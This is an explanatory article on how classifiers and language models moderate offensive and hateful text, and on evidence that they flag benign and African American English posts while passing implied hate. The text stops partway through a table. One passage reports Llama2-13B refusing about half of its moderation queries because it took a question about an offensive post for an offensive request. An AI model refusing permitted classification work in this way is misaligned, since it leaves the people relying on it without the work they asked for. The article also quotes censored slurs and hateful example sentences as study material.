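# Over-moderation in language models: benign and African American English text flagged as offensive, hateful text excused as opinion

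## How language models are used to judge offensive and hateful text

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing them, hiding them or sending them to a person for review. Large platforms receive more posts than people can read, so software screens them first. For about a decade, that software was mostly trained classifiers, programs that give each post a score. Platforms are now turning to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can take a written rule and a post and return a judgement in words.

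Audits have found that the same moderation systems both flag harmless posts (over-moderation) and pass hateful ones (under-moderation). Discourse, a forum software company, gives the example of a post containing "I f*****g love you man", which its add-on for detecting toxic posts flags at the default settings. An invented example of a hateful post that such a system could miss is "I have nothing against them, but a street is never quite safe once families of that religion move in." It accuses everyone of one faith of being dangerous, but its tone is mild and it contains no swear words or slurs. The Discourse add-on relies on Perspective API, a Google scoring service. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) concludes from a review of 241 papers that the service systematically misses implied hate.

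### What goes in and what comes out

A classifier is trained on thousands of comments that people have marked as acceptable or not. Training adjusts the program until its scores match those marks as closely as possible. The program is never given the written rules, so it has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Any feature those examples share can therefore raise a score, even if the labellers did not object to it.

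Google's *Get started with Perspective API* shows how to use a finished classifier. The developer sends the text of a comment and names an attribute, such as toxicity, and the service returns a score between 0 and 1. In the guide's examples, a friendly greeting gets a low score and another comment gets 0.9. Whoever runs the site picks a threshold, and the software acts on posts that score above it. Discourse suggests a threshold of about 0.85 for warning users before they post and above 0.9 for flagging posts to moderators. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also more harmless text.

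Hartmann and colleagues reject an explanation, quoted in a GitHub thread, that a toxicity score of 0.8 means eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. Familiar cut-offs such as 0.7 are therefore conventions, and a site that adopts one without testing it on its own posts doesn't know how well it will work there.

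OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a similar service that returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of thirteen categories. The company warns that it keeps upgrading the model, so anyone who has set their own score thresholds may have to adjust them. Neither the endpoint nor Perspective returns a written reason.

A general-purpose language model works differently because it receives the moderation policy along with the post. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several models posts from the social network Bluesky and the network's moderation policy, which is about 3,000 words in full. Each model returned a label such as "rude" or "safe" rather than a score, so there was no threshold to adjust. What the models flagged depended instead on how the policy was worded. On the same randomly drawn posts, they flagged the largest share when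 the prompt contained only short definitions of the labels, well above the share flagged by human annotators. Adding detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the share the models flagged.

A model of this kind will also write a rationale if the prompt asks for one. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives a template for a prompt with instructions, definitions, what violates the policy, what does not, and a few examples near the boundary. The model answers with 0 or 1, or with a short record containing a verdict, the rule broken and a rationale. The guide's sample rationale is "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing." gpt-oss-safeguard is only partly an example of this kind of model, since OpenAI fine-tuned it for safety labelling but left the policy to the developer. It writes its reasoning in a separate channel before the verdict, but the short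 rationale in the record comes after the verdict. A moderator who reads only the record sees only this later rationale, and whether such text explains the verdict is an open question.

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe under a set policy. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta built an early one from a small general model and a data set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the prompt for a later version, Llama Guard 4, contains a list of fourteen numbered categories of unsafe content (S10 is hate), followed by the conversation and an instruction to assess the last message. The model outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", with a category code such as S10 on the next line if the message is unsafe, and gives no rationale.

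An operator can still apply a threshold to the probabilities behind the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it outputs one, and Inan and colleagues point out that the probability of the first word can serve as a score. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.4 and "safe" 0.6, the post passes by default, but an operator who flags any post with an "unsafe" probability above 0.3 would stop it. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, routinely uses such a probability. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes it as returning the likelihood of "Yes" to the question of whether a text violates the policy, with 0.5 as the cut-off.

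Guard models are not interchangeable, because their makers built them to detect different sets of harms. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three of them on the same sentences using kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what would be expected by chance. Llama Guard's kappa was 0.34 with one of the other two models and 0.30 with the other. Llama Guard's categories give heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property, which have little to do with hate.

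Operators combine these systems. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning through a policy is slow and takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI itself runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the posts they flag to the reasoning model.

### Profane, offensive and hateful

Profane text contains swear words, as in "That goal was f***ing beautiful." Offensive text is rude or hurtful, as in "You are an idiot, stop posting." Hateful text attacks people for belonging to a protected group, as in "People from that country are animals." A post can be all three, but swearing is neither necessary nor sufficient for a post to be offensive or hateful.

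Perspective's main score, toxicity, measures something close to offensiveness. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rudeness or unreasonableness likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and lists profanity and identity attack as separately scored attributes. Hartmann and colleagues found that some researchers used the toxicity score to study hate speech without mentioning that the two differ.

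The difference between offensive and hateful text can be a single clause in a definition. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks twenty definitions from research, platform rules and official documents into components and rebuilds them from those components. In this taxonomy, content that "conveys malevolent intentions toward a group or an individual" is only offensive. It becomes hate speech if the malice is also motivated by inherent characteristics attributed to the group. Another optional component lists those characteristics, and the lists differ between definitions.

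The same post can count as hate speech under one definition and not under another. An invented example is "Rich people are parasites and should be driven out of town." The list that Melis and colleagues use includes social status, so under that definition the post is hate speech. OpenAI's definition of hate covers race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste, but not wealth. OpenAI classes hostility towards other groups as harassment (its own example is chess players). Definitions also differ on slurs. The 2023 Llama Guard policy put any statement that contains a slur in its hate category. Read literally, this includes a greeting between friends that uses a slur. The hate category in Llama Guard 4 does not mention slurs.

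Melis and colleagues tested whether a fuller definition improved the verdicts of three small models, all from before 2025, and got uneven results. More detail reduced missed hate in some cases and wrongful flags in others, and the effect varied with the model and the data. Results were more consistent for the newer models in a 2026 study by Majumdar and colleagues, all of which improved when the prompt included enforcement rules. The two studies differ in too many ways to say that newer models have solved the problem, but the 2026 result is the better guide to current systems.

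### Counting the errors

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that a system wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of forbidden posts that it misses, and recall is the share of forbidden posts that it catches. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are forbidden.

A system with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. In an invented example, a forum receives 10,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful. The system catches 180 of the hateful posts (90%) and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800 (5%). Only 180 of the 670 flagged posts are hateful, a precision of 27%. Precision is this low because acceptable posts far outnumber hateful ones. Overall accuracy is also misleading here, since a system that flagged nothing would classify 98% of the posts correctly.

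Now suppose that for one group of speakers the false positive rate is 10%, with everything else the same.

| Case (10,000 posts) | Hateful posts | Caught | Wrongful flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false positive rate | 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 10% false positive rate | 200 | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 5% false positive rate, hate much rarer | 29 | 26 | 499 | 5% |

The system catches as much hate among these speakers as among others, but it wrongly flags 980 of their posts, compared with 490 for others. Someone in the group who writes ten acceptable posts a day will lose one a day on average, while other people will lose one every two days. If the group writes a tenth of all posts, the forum's overall false positive rate rises only from 5% to 5.5%, so the disparity is hard to see in that figure.

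The last row of the table uses a rate of hate measured in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in September 2022, and an estimated 0.29% were hateful. In tests of detection systems on these tweets, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, caught much of the hate but with very low precision. The classifiers' false positives were mainly tweets that were profane or aggressive but attacked no protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5%.

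These classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, which is good enough for choosing which tweets human reviewers should look at first. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using the software for that and leaving the decision to people.

On Bluesky, Majumdar and colleagues found a trade-off between catching violations and avoiding false flags. Their figures cover all harmful content, including pornography and self-harm, not just hate. On 1,000 random posts, everything that Bluesky's own moderation service flagged was a real violation, but it caught only 12% of the violations. Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, caught 67% with a precision of 55%. Llama Guard scored 0.14 on F1, which combines precision and recall, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving it the full platform policy did not close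 the gap. Only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) broke the rules, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between 12% and 67% is large.

### African American English

Among the groups affected by unequal error rates, speakers of African American English (AAE) have drawn the most attention. AAE is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and some people who are not Black also grow up with it. It has its own rules and is not slang or careless English. Those rules differ in places from the rules of Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach.

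One well-known feature is habitual "be", an unchanging "be" that marks a habit, so "She be working late" means that she often works late. AAE speakers can also leave out "is" and "are", so "She working late" means that she is doing it now. They can do this roughly where SAE speakers could shorten the verb to "'s" or "'re", so the verb stays in "I know where she is". The third feature is negative concord, in which several negative words express one negation, much as in standard Spanish. For example, "She didn't tell nobody nothing" means that she didn't tell anybody anything.

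Nothing in this grammar is rude, but Hartmann and colleagues list AAE among the kinds of text that Perspective flags disproportionately, and they report the same pattern in academic classifiers. Biased human labels are an obvious possible cause. For Perspective, however, the paper says outsiders cannot determine the cause, because Jigsaw never documented who labelled its training comments or what instructions the labellers had.

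### The end of Perspective API

That question may now stay unanswered, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. The company stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

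Perspective had been free since 2017 and covered eighteen languages. By Jigsaw's count, it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The *New York Times* used it, and researchers relied on it heavily to measure online abuse and to grade the output of language models.

Jigsaw's notice mentions unspecified tools inspired by Perspective but doesn't name a successor. Language models are fairly clearly taking its place. When a user on the Discourse forum posted the news and asked whether to switch to general language models, the reply was yes. Chance and Chang list OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AllenAI, among the systems positioned to replace Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues see an advantage in guard models that accept a definition in the prompt, since Perspective users had to use Jigsaw's definition.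 They add that whoever writes the prompt then chooses the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models.

Switching Perspective off does not remove its influence, because developers, including teams at Google and DeepMind, used it to filter text it rated toxic out of their language models' training data. Hartmann and colleagues argue that because Perspective over-flagged African American English (AAE), this filtering removed a disproportionate amount of AAE text and left the models worse at understanding the people who write it.

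## Wrongful flags and missed hate in the same systems

Researchers who counted both wrongful flags and missed hate in the same moderation systems usually found many of each. The harmless posts that a system flagged were often a different kind of text from the hateful posts it passed. If a system made only one of these errors, its operator could correct it by raising the threshold to flag fewer posts or lowering it to flag more, but neither change would fix both.

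### GPT-4's mistakes, sorted by cause

*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) tested models that are now several generations old on 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of them toxic according to the median of five human ratings. The researchers gave each model Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and asked it to score each comment from 1 to 10 and explain the score. With a cut-off of 5, GPT-4 missed 22% of the toxic comments. Its precision was 0.71, which means that it wrongly flagged about 32% of the acceptable ones, since half the sample was toxic. Perspective, with a cut-off of 0.5, missed more of the toxic comments (39%) and wrongly flagged a similar share of the acceptable ones (about 29%).

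Two raters then sorted 100 of GPT-4's wrongful flags and 100 of its misses by cause, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.85). Rough language explained 34% of the wrongful flags. For example, GPT-4 flagged "Yo n***a wears jean shorts" for "using derogatory racial slurs", though people had rated it as not toxic. Tone explained another 13%, sexual content 10% and stereotypes 8%.

In 28% of the wrongful flags, the two raters sided with GPT-4 against the original human label. If that share held for the whole sample, the false positive rate would be about 23% rather than 32%, which is still high. Kumar and colleagues report that in 47% of the wrongful flags, GPT-4 mistook someone mentioned in a comment for the target of harassment. For example, it flagged a complaint about a sports team's "foolish coach" on the grounds that the coach would find it hurtful, although the coach was not part of the conversation.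 That 47% is not one of the categories in the paper's table, so it must overlap with them.

GPT-4 treated 23% of the toxic comments it missed as sarcasm or humour and 22% as opinion, especially when the opinion was phrased as a question. The paper's example praises an unnamed "they" for cheap goods and ends "Why do you think that's not beneficial?" Out of context it's hard to see what the raters objected to, and Kumar and colleagues can only point to earlier research linking rhetorical questions to conversations that become unpleasant. A better example is a comment that there is hunger and illiteracy "only in Nigeria", which the human raters found toxic but GPT-4 passed because it attacked no individual.

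That comment belongs to the largest group of misses, those with no direct attack on anyone. This group's share is 45% in the paper's table but 27% in its text. The 45% figure looks more likely to be right, because the table's categories then add up to 97%, compared with only 79% if the share is 27%.

In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 apply the rules of Reddit communities, and it missed some obvious violations. In the world news community, it failed to flag a reply that called another user a moron. Attacks made up 49% of its misses there.

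### Models that lean one way

Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024), in *Please note that I'm just an AI*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and fourteen open models from 2022 and 2023 whether posts were offensive. The posts came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which draws on Reddit, Twitter and hate sites and contains many jokes and remarks built on stereotypes. The main test had 2,407 offensive posts and 1,940 inoffensive ones. A smaller test of 182 posts covered microaggressions, slights subtler than open hate.

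Many of the models gave one answer far too often. The two Falcon models and Vicuna-33B over-predicted "offensive", while Dolly-v2-12B, OPT-IML-1.3B, Vicuna-7B, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B over-predicted "non-offensive". In the main test, Vicuna-33B correctly labelled 92% of the offensive posts but only 15% of the inoffensive ones. The smaller Vicuna-7B correctly labelled only 21% of the offensive posts but 88% of the inoffensive ones. GPT-4 did best, correctly labelling 89% of the offensive posts and 83% of the inoffensive ones.

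Llama2-13B mostly gave no usable answer. It refused about half the time, and in many refusals it treated a question about an offensive post as an offensive request.

To find out what led models to label posts offensive, Dönmez and colleagues separated 1,522 posts with profanity from 1,043 that had none but included words associated with stereotypes. Human annotators also marked the profane posts as offensive more often, so some difference in the models' labels is justified. But the difference was much larger for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also passed some posts in the stereotype group that people had marked as offensive. OPT-IML-1.3B was the most extreme, labeling almost only profane posts "offensive". A model that relies on profanity this heavily will flag friendly swearing and pass politely worded stereotypes.

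This comparison shows only a correlation, because profane posts may differ from other posts in more than their swear words. Tests that change only the swear word are better evidence of its effect.

The balance between misses and wrongful flags also varies by community and model version. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, 87% of GPT-3.5's errors across 95 Reddit communities were misses, but in a community for sharing adult images, 68% were wrongful flags. With the same prompts and comments, median recall fell from 63% to 40% between OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of the model, while precision rose from 75% to 83%. A site using GPT-3.5 would have started missing much more abuse after the update without changing anything itself.

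### Both errors in commercial services

Many sites buy moderation as a service. Hartmann, who also led the 2026 review of research on Perspective, had earlier audited five such services with Oueslati and other colleagues. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports the results of about five million queries sent between March and August 2024, so it describes the services as they were then. The posts came from four data sets with roughly equal numbers of hateful and acceptable texts. The table gives the error rates on two of them: HateXplain, which consists of short posts with mostly explicit hate, and SBIC, where much of the hate is implied.

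| Service | HateXplain: wrongly flagged | HateXplain: missed | SBIC: wrongly flagged | SBIC: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language API | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective API | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

OpenAI's endpoint looks far too strict on HateXplain and far too lenient on SBIC. Lowering its threshold to catch the implied hate in SBIC would flag even more of the acceptable posts in HateXplain. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because Hartmann and colleagues chose the category scores that best fitted each data set. Still, all five services wrongly flagged a larger share on HateXplain and missed a larger share on SBIC.

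To find the causes, the team used SHAP, a method that masks words in a text and measures how much each one contributes to the score. Two coders then classified 928 wrongful flags and 1,086 misses. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up from 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of a service's wrongful flags. Across the services, descriptive statements about a group made up 9% to 35%, and text answering hate made up 6% to 9%. Among the misses, implied hate was the largest category for nearly every service, at 19% to 28%. In another 8% to 15%, the post referred to its target by a paraphrase or a term the service apparently didn't recognise. Friendly words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" could also push hateful sentences towards a pass.

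The coders' agreement was only moderate to substantial (kappas of about 0.6). They also disputed some of the original labels, judging 2% to 13% of the supposed wrongful flags to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses to be acceptable. The percentages are therefore rough, but the disputed cases are too few to account for error rates of 40% or 50%.

Hartmann and colleagues also took sentences about minority groups and replaced only the group's name with that of the dominant group. Most minority names raised the score, and LGBTQIA+ terms, above all "gay", had the largest and most consistent effect. Names for Latino and Asian people had little effect or lowered it. OpenAI's endpoint showed the least bias of the five.

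In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing a neutral name for a minority group were labelled "hate speech", which suggests how a classifier could learn to treat such names as warning signs. That classifier would flag people who talk about their own group, and it would have less evidence for detecting hateful posts that avoid the name. In the worst case in the audit, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless.

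### Slurs in friendly sentences

The texts in these data sets differ in many ways, which makes it hard to say why one service flags a post and another doesn't. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, instead built 1.3 million sentences from templates. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a stock phrase. About 958,500 were hateful, most of them ending with a call for exclusion or harm, and the rest were positive or neutral. Seven systems scored them: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, the general models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, and Perspective.

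The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. These averages are a poor guide to how much each system would flag, because each system has its own scale. Fasching and Lelkes worked out from the verdicts that OpenAI's endpoint flags a text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63.

Differences within one system are more informative. OpenAI's endpoint gave hateful sentences an average score of 0.81 when they were about Christians and 0.42 when the same phrases were about "woke people". Part of that gap may be policy rather than error, since OpenAI's definition of hate covers religion but not political views. The general models received no definition of hate speech in this experiment, so they could also differ over which groups count as protected.

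Five of the systems gave positive sentences without slurs average scores below 0.02, while Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Mistral's endpoint gave positive sentences about white nationalists more than 0.99, and OpenAI's gave them 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes discuss this under false positives, but a platform that bans praise for racist movements would want those sentences flagged and would consider OpenAI's low score the mistake.

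The systems disagreed most over positive sentences that contained a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people." When the slur was for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's endpoint gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude's scores reflected the slur regardless of context, while those from OpenAI's endpoint reflected the positive sentiment.

The paper treats these sentences as implicit hate speech, which would make OpenAI's low scores misses. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the university's account of the study, describes them as slurs in non-hateful contexts, which would make Claude's high scores wrongful flags. A stranger who calls a whole group by a slur and then praises it is hardly being friendly, but a member of the group could mean the sentence affectionately. The template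 doesn't identify the speaker, so the scores show that two widely used systems can disagree about the same sentence, but not which one is wrong.

The score at which the general models flagged a sentence also varied by group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence that contained the most severe slur for Black people, however low they had scored it. An operator adjusting such a model can't assume that it applies the same threshold to every group.

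### Recent Claude models on news comments

Almost all the systems described so far date from 2024 or earlier. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) reports how newer models label Civil Comments, an archive of reader comments from news sites. Crowd workers, usually four per comment, had rated each comment without seeing what it replied to. A comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and 7.6% of the 1.25 million comments met that test. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were given the same question as the raters. Haiku labelled every comment, and Sonnet labelled a sample of about 60,000.

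The first two rows of the table show the models' own verdicts. For the next two, the models rated comments from 0 to 100, and only the highest-rated comments were counted as flagged. About as many comments were flagged this way as the crowd called toxic. Detoxify is an older open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw.

| Who labelled | Share flagged | Toxic comments missed | Acceptable comments wrongly flagged | Kappa with crowd label |
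|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own verdict | 22.3% | 35% | 19% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, own verdict | 27.1% | 26% | 23% | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, crowd's flag rate | 7.5% | 63% | 5% | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, crowd's flag rate | 7.5% | 62% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Detoxify, crowd's flag rate | 7.6% | 46% | 4% | 0.50 |
| One crowd rater, against the others | 10.0% | 41% | 7% | 0.43 |

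Haiku flagged almost three times as many comments as the crowd did and still missed a third of those the crowd called toxic. Only about 22% of its flags were correct by the crowd's label. No system could be expected to match that label exactly, because it is noisy. One rater misses 41% of what the other raters call toxic, as the last row shows. But a single rater wrongly flags far fewer acceptable comments than either Claude model does when it gives its own verdict.

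The word "you" caused many of the wrongful flags. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but changed its verdict when "they" replaced "you". It flagged 12% of the acceptable comments that contained no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

Comments that use "you" a lot may be ruder, so Yue and Vance ran two checks. They first looked only at comments in which no rater had found anything wrong, not even an insult. Haiku's false positive rate still rose from 8% to 43%. They then took every comment in the smaller sample that contained "you" and rewrote it in the third person, leaving the rest of the wording alone. Haiku's false positive rate fell from 18.8% to 15.8%, but the share of toxic comments it caught also fell, from 65.0% to 60.7%. "You" does appear in real insults, so a model that relies on it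 makes some correct flags as well as wrongful ones.

The Civil Comments labels are for toxicity, but Yue and Vance also tested Haiku on Reddit conversations that other researchers had labelled for hate speech. When they asked whether a post was toxic, Haiku flagged 33% of the posts without hate speech, and the published totals imply that it missed only about 5% of the hateful ones. When they asked about hate speech instead, it flagged 6% of the posts without hate speech and missed roughly 56% of the hateful ones. Some of the 33% were surely rude posts that deserved the label "toxic", so not all are errors. Still, neither question gives a good result for a site that wants to remove hate and leave rudeness alone.

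### What a threshold can and cannot change

Changing the question on Reddit had much the same effect as raising a threshold, with fewer wrongful flags but more misses. The scores Kumar and colleagues collected from GPT-4 show the same trade-off. With a cut-off of 2 out of 10, GPT-4 missed 5% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 69% of the acceptable ones. With a cut-off of 10, it missed 75% and wrongly flagged about 2%.

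Operators cannot always fix both wrongful flags and missed hate by changing the score at which a system flags posts. A threshold can fully separate hateful posts from harmless ones only if every hateful post scores higher than every harmless one. Suppose a system gives a score of 0.8 to a friendly post with a swear word in it, and 0.3 to a politely worded post that calls everyone of one religion dangerous. A threshold of 0.2 flags both posts, a threshold of 0.9 passes both, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the friendly post and passes the hateful one. No threshold gets both right, because the friendly post scores higher than the hateful one.

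AUC is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen hateful post higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. It doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a post. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, OpenAI's endpoint had an AUC of 0.81 on SBIC. The acceptable post therefore outranked the hateful one in about one pair in five, and no threshold could have classified both posts in such a pair correctly. Google's service reached only 0.52 on HateXplain, barely better than guessing.

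Thresholds explain part of the errors. On ToxiGen, a data set of mostly machine-written sentences with implied hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the acceptable ones. Its AUC was 0.83, so it often scored hateful sentences higher than acceptable ones but still failed to flag them. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts, with a moderate rise in wrongful flags. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ask providers for much better guidance on setting thresholds.

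The Civil Comments study separates the two causes with a comparison at equal flag rates. Holding Claude Haiku 5.5 to the crowd's flag rate cut its wrongful flags from 19% to 5% of acceptable comments but raised its misses from 35% to 63%. The bias towards "you" remained. Haiku flagged acceptable comments with four or more second-person words about five times as often as those with none, and the ratio was above three for all seven language models in the study.

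Detoxify flagged almost the same share of comments as Haiku did under that limit, but its miss rate was 46% against Haiku's 63%, and its wrongful-flag rate was 4% against 5%. Detoxify had an advantage because its training data came from Jigsaw, whose definition of toxicity the crowd raters also used. Even so, the comparison shows that reducing one kind of error doesn't always mean increasing the other.

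## How human labels tied African American English to offence

Classifiers such as Detoxify learn from comments that people have labelled, so they also learn the labellers' mistakes. The best documented case concerns African American English (AAE). Studies published between 2019 and 2022 found that annotators marked AAE posts as offensive more often than other posts, and that classifiers came to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offence. Those classifiers are obsolete and their error rates are out of date, but the studies show how AAE became linked to offence.

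For example, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him", and AAE speakers understand the sentence as harmless.

### How a classifier picks up the link

In an invented example, annotators label 40% of the AAE posts in a training set "offensive" and 20% of the other posts. The odds of the label are the number of posts with it divided by the number without it. These odds are 40/60, or about 0.67, for AAE posts and 20/80, or 0.25, for the others.

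Suppose two people post the same mild complaint about a referee, one in AAE and one not, and its content doubles the odds for each post. The odds for the AAE post rise to 1.33, a probability of 57%, and the odds for the other post rise to 0.5, a probability of 33%. A site with a threshold of 50% flags only the AAE post. To reach that threshold, the content of an AAE post has to multiply the odds by 1.5, while the content of a non-AAE post has to multiply them by 4.

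The classifier gets no label showing which posts are in AAE, but if a word such as "finna" (about to) often appears in posts labelled "offensive", that word will raise the offensiveness score of any post that contains it.

If the annotators were wrong about half of the AAE posts they called offensive, correct labels would have marked 20% of posts in each dialect as offensive, and both complaints would have scored 33%. If the annotators were right, 57% is a fair estimate of the chance that an AAE post with that content is offensive. Even then, someone who wrote a harmless one has it removed because of what other people wrote in the same dialect.

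### Estimating the dialect of a tweet

To find out whether real labels follow this pattern, researchers need to know which posts are in AAE. Most have used an estimator from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built it from 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States posted in 2013.

For each tweet, the team looked up the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census block group it came from, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. They then averaged these percentages over each user's tweets. A statistical model used the averages to learn four vocabularies, one for each group. It was built on the assumption that every tweet mixes the four and that a user's mix tends to resemble the population of the places they tweet from. The model went through the tweets several hundred times, each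 time reassigning every word to a vocabulary based on the word's usual vocabulary, the rest of the tweet and where the user tweeted from. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore get a low AAE score if its words are common everywhere.

The results fit what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as likely in the Black-aligned vocabulary as elsewhere, and 13 were over a hundred times as likely. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in tweets by users with strongly Black-aligned language as in tweets by users with strongly white-aligned language. The model used only single words, so the result for habitual "be", a construction of several words, is a fairly independent check.

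The estimate describes the words in a tweet, not its author. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures only a "rough proxy" for the author's likely background. Sap and colleagues compared the estimate with the race 4,132 Twitter users reported in a survey. The correlation between a high AAE score and being African American was only 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

A word-based estimate also can't separate grammar from slang, spelling or swearing. Researchers usually count a tweet as AAE only if the model gives it a probability of at least 80%, which selects the tweets that look least like Standard American English (SAE). People who mix the two varieties are probably under-represented. For lack of anything better, researchers still use the data and the 80% cut-off, for example in *How AI Fails* (2025), a teaching tool about dialect bias.

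### Two data sets and their classifiers

Sap and colleagues applied the estimator to two popular collections of labelled tweets. The Davidson set, published by Thomas Davidson and others in 2017, has 24,783 tweets that crowd workers labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta set, published by Antigoni Founta and others in 2018, has about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in the Davidson set (0.42) and with "abusive" in the Founta set (0.35).

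The team then trained a classifier on each set and tested each one on tweets it had not seen. The Davidson classifier labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive white-aligned ones. The Founta classifier wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned ones. It also labelled as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as hateful, abusive or spam, but only 4.2% of such AAE tweets.

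The 46.3% is the best known of these figures and the least reliable. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, split the Davidson set in the same proportions and found that annotators had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in the test portion as toxic. That left only 49 AAE tweets that a classifier could wrongly flag. With so few tweets, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. A classifier of the same design in that study wrongly flagged 38%. The gap between the dialects is too large to be chance, but the Founta figures are more reliable because 29% of the AAE tweets there had no toxic label.

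Such figures may also be too low, because a flag counts as wrongful only if the annotators had labelled the tweet inoffensive. If both the annotators and the classifier mistook a harmless AAE tweet for an offensive one, the flag counts as correct.

Both sets contain unusually many swear words and slurs because their creators searched for tweets with terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. Founta's team added such tweets to a random sample. The classifiers therefore also needed a test on ordinary tweets. Among the surveyed users, the Davidson classifier rated 20.0% of African American users' tweets as offensive and 13.5% of white users' tweets, a ratio of 1.5, much smaller than the fivefold gap in the test set. The difference between datasets was even larger for Perspective, whose toxicity score had a correlation of 0.45 with AAE in the Founta set and only 0.06 in 100,000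 random tweets.

### The same gap in five data sets

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets: Davidson's own earlier set, the Founta set, two by Zeerak Waseem (the earlier one with Dirk Hovy), and one by Jennifer Golbeck and others. They ran all five classifiers on tweets by users whose language was on average at least 80% Black-aligned or at least 80% white-aligned.

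| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
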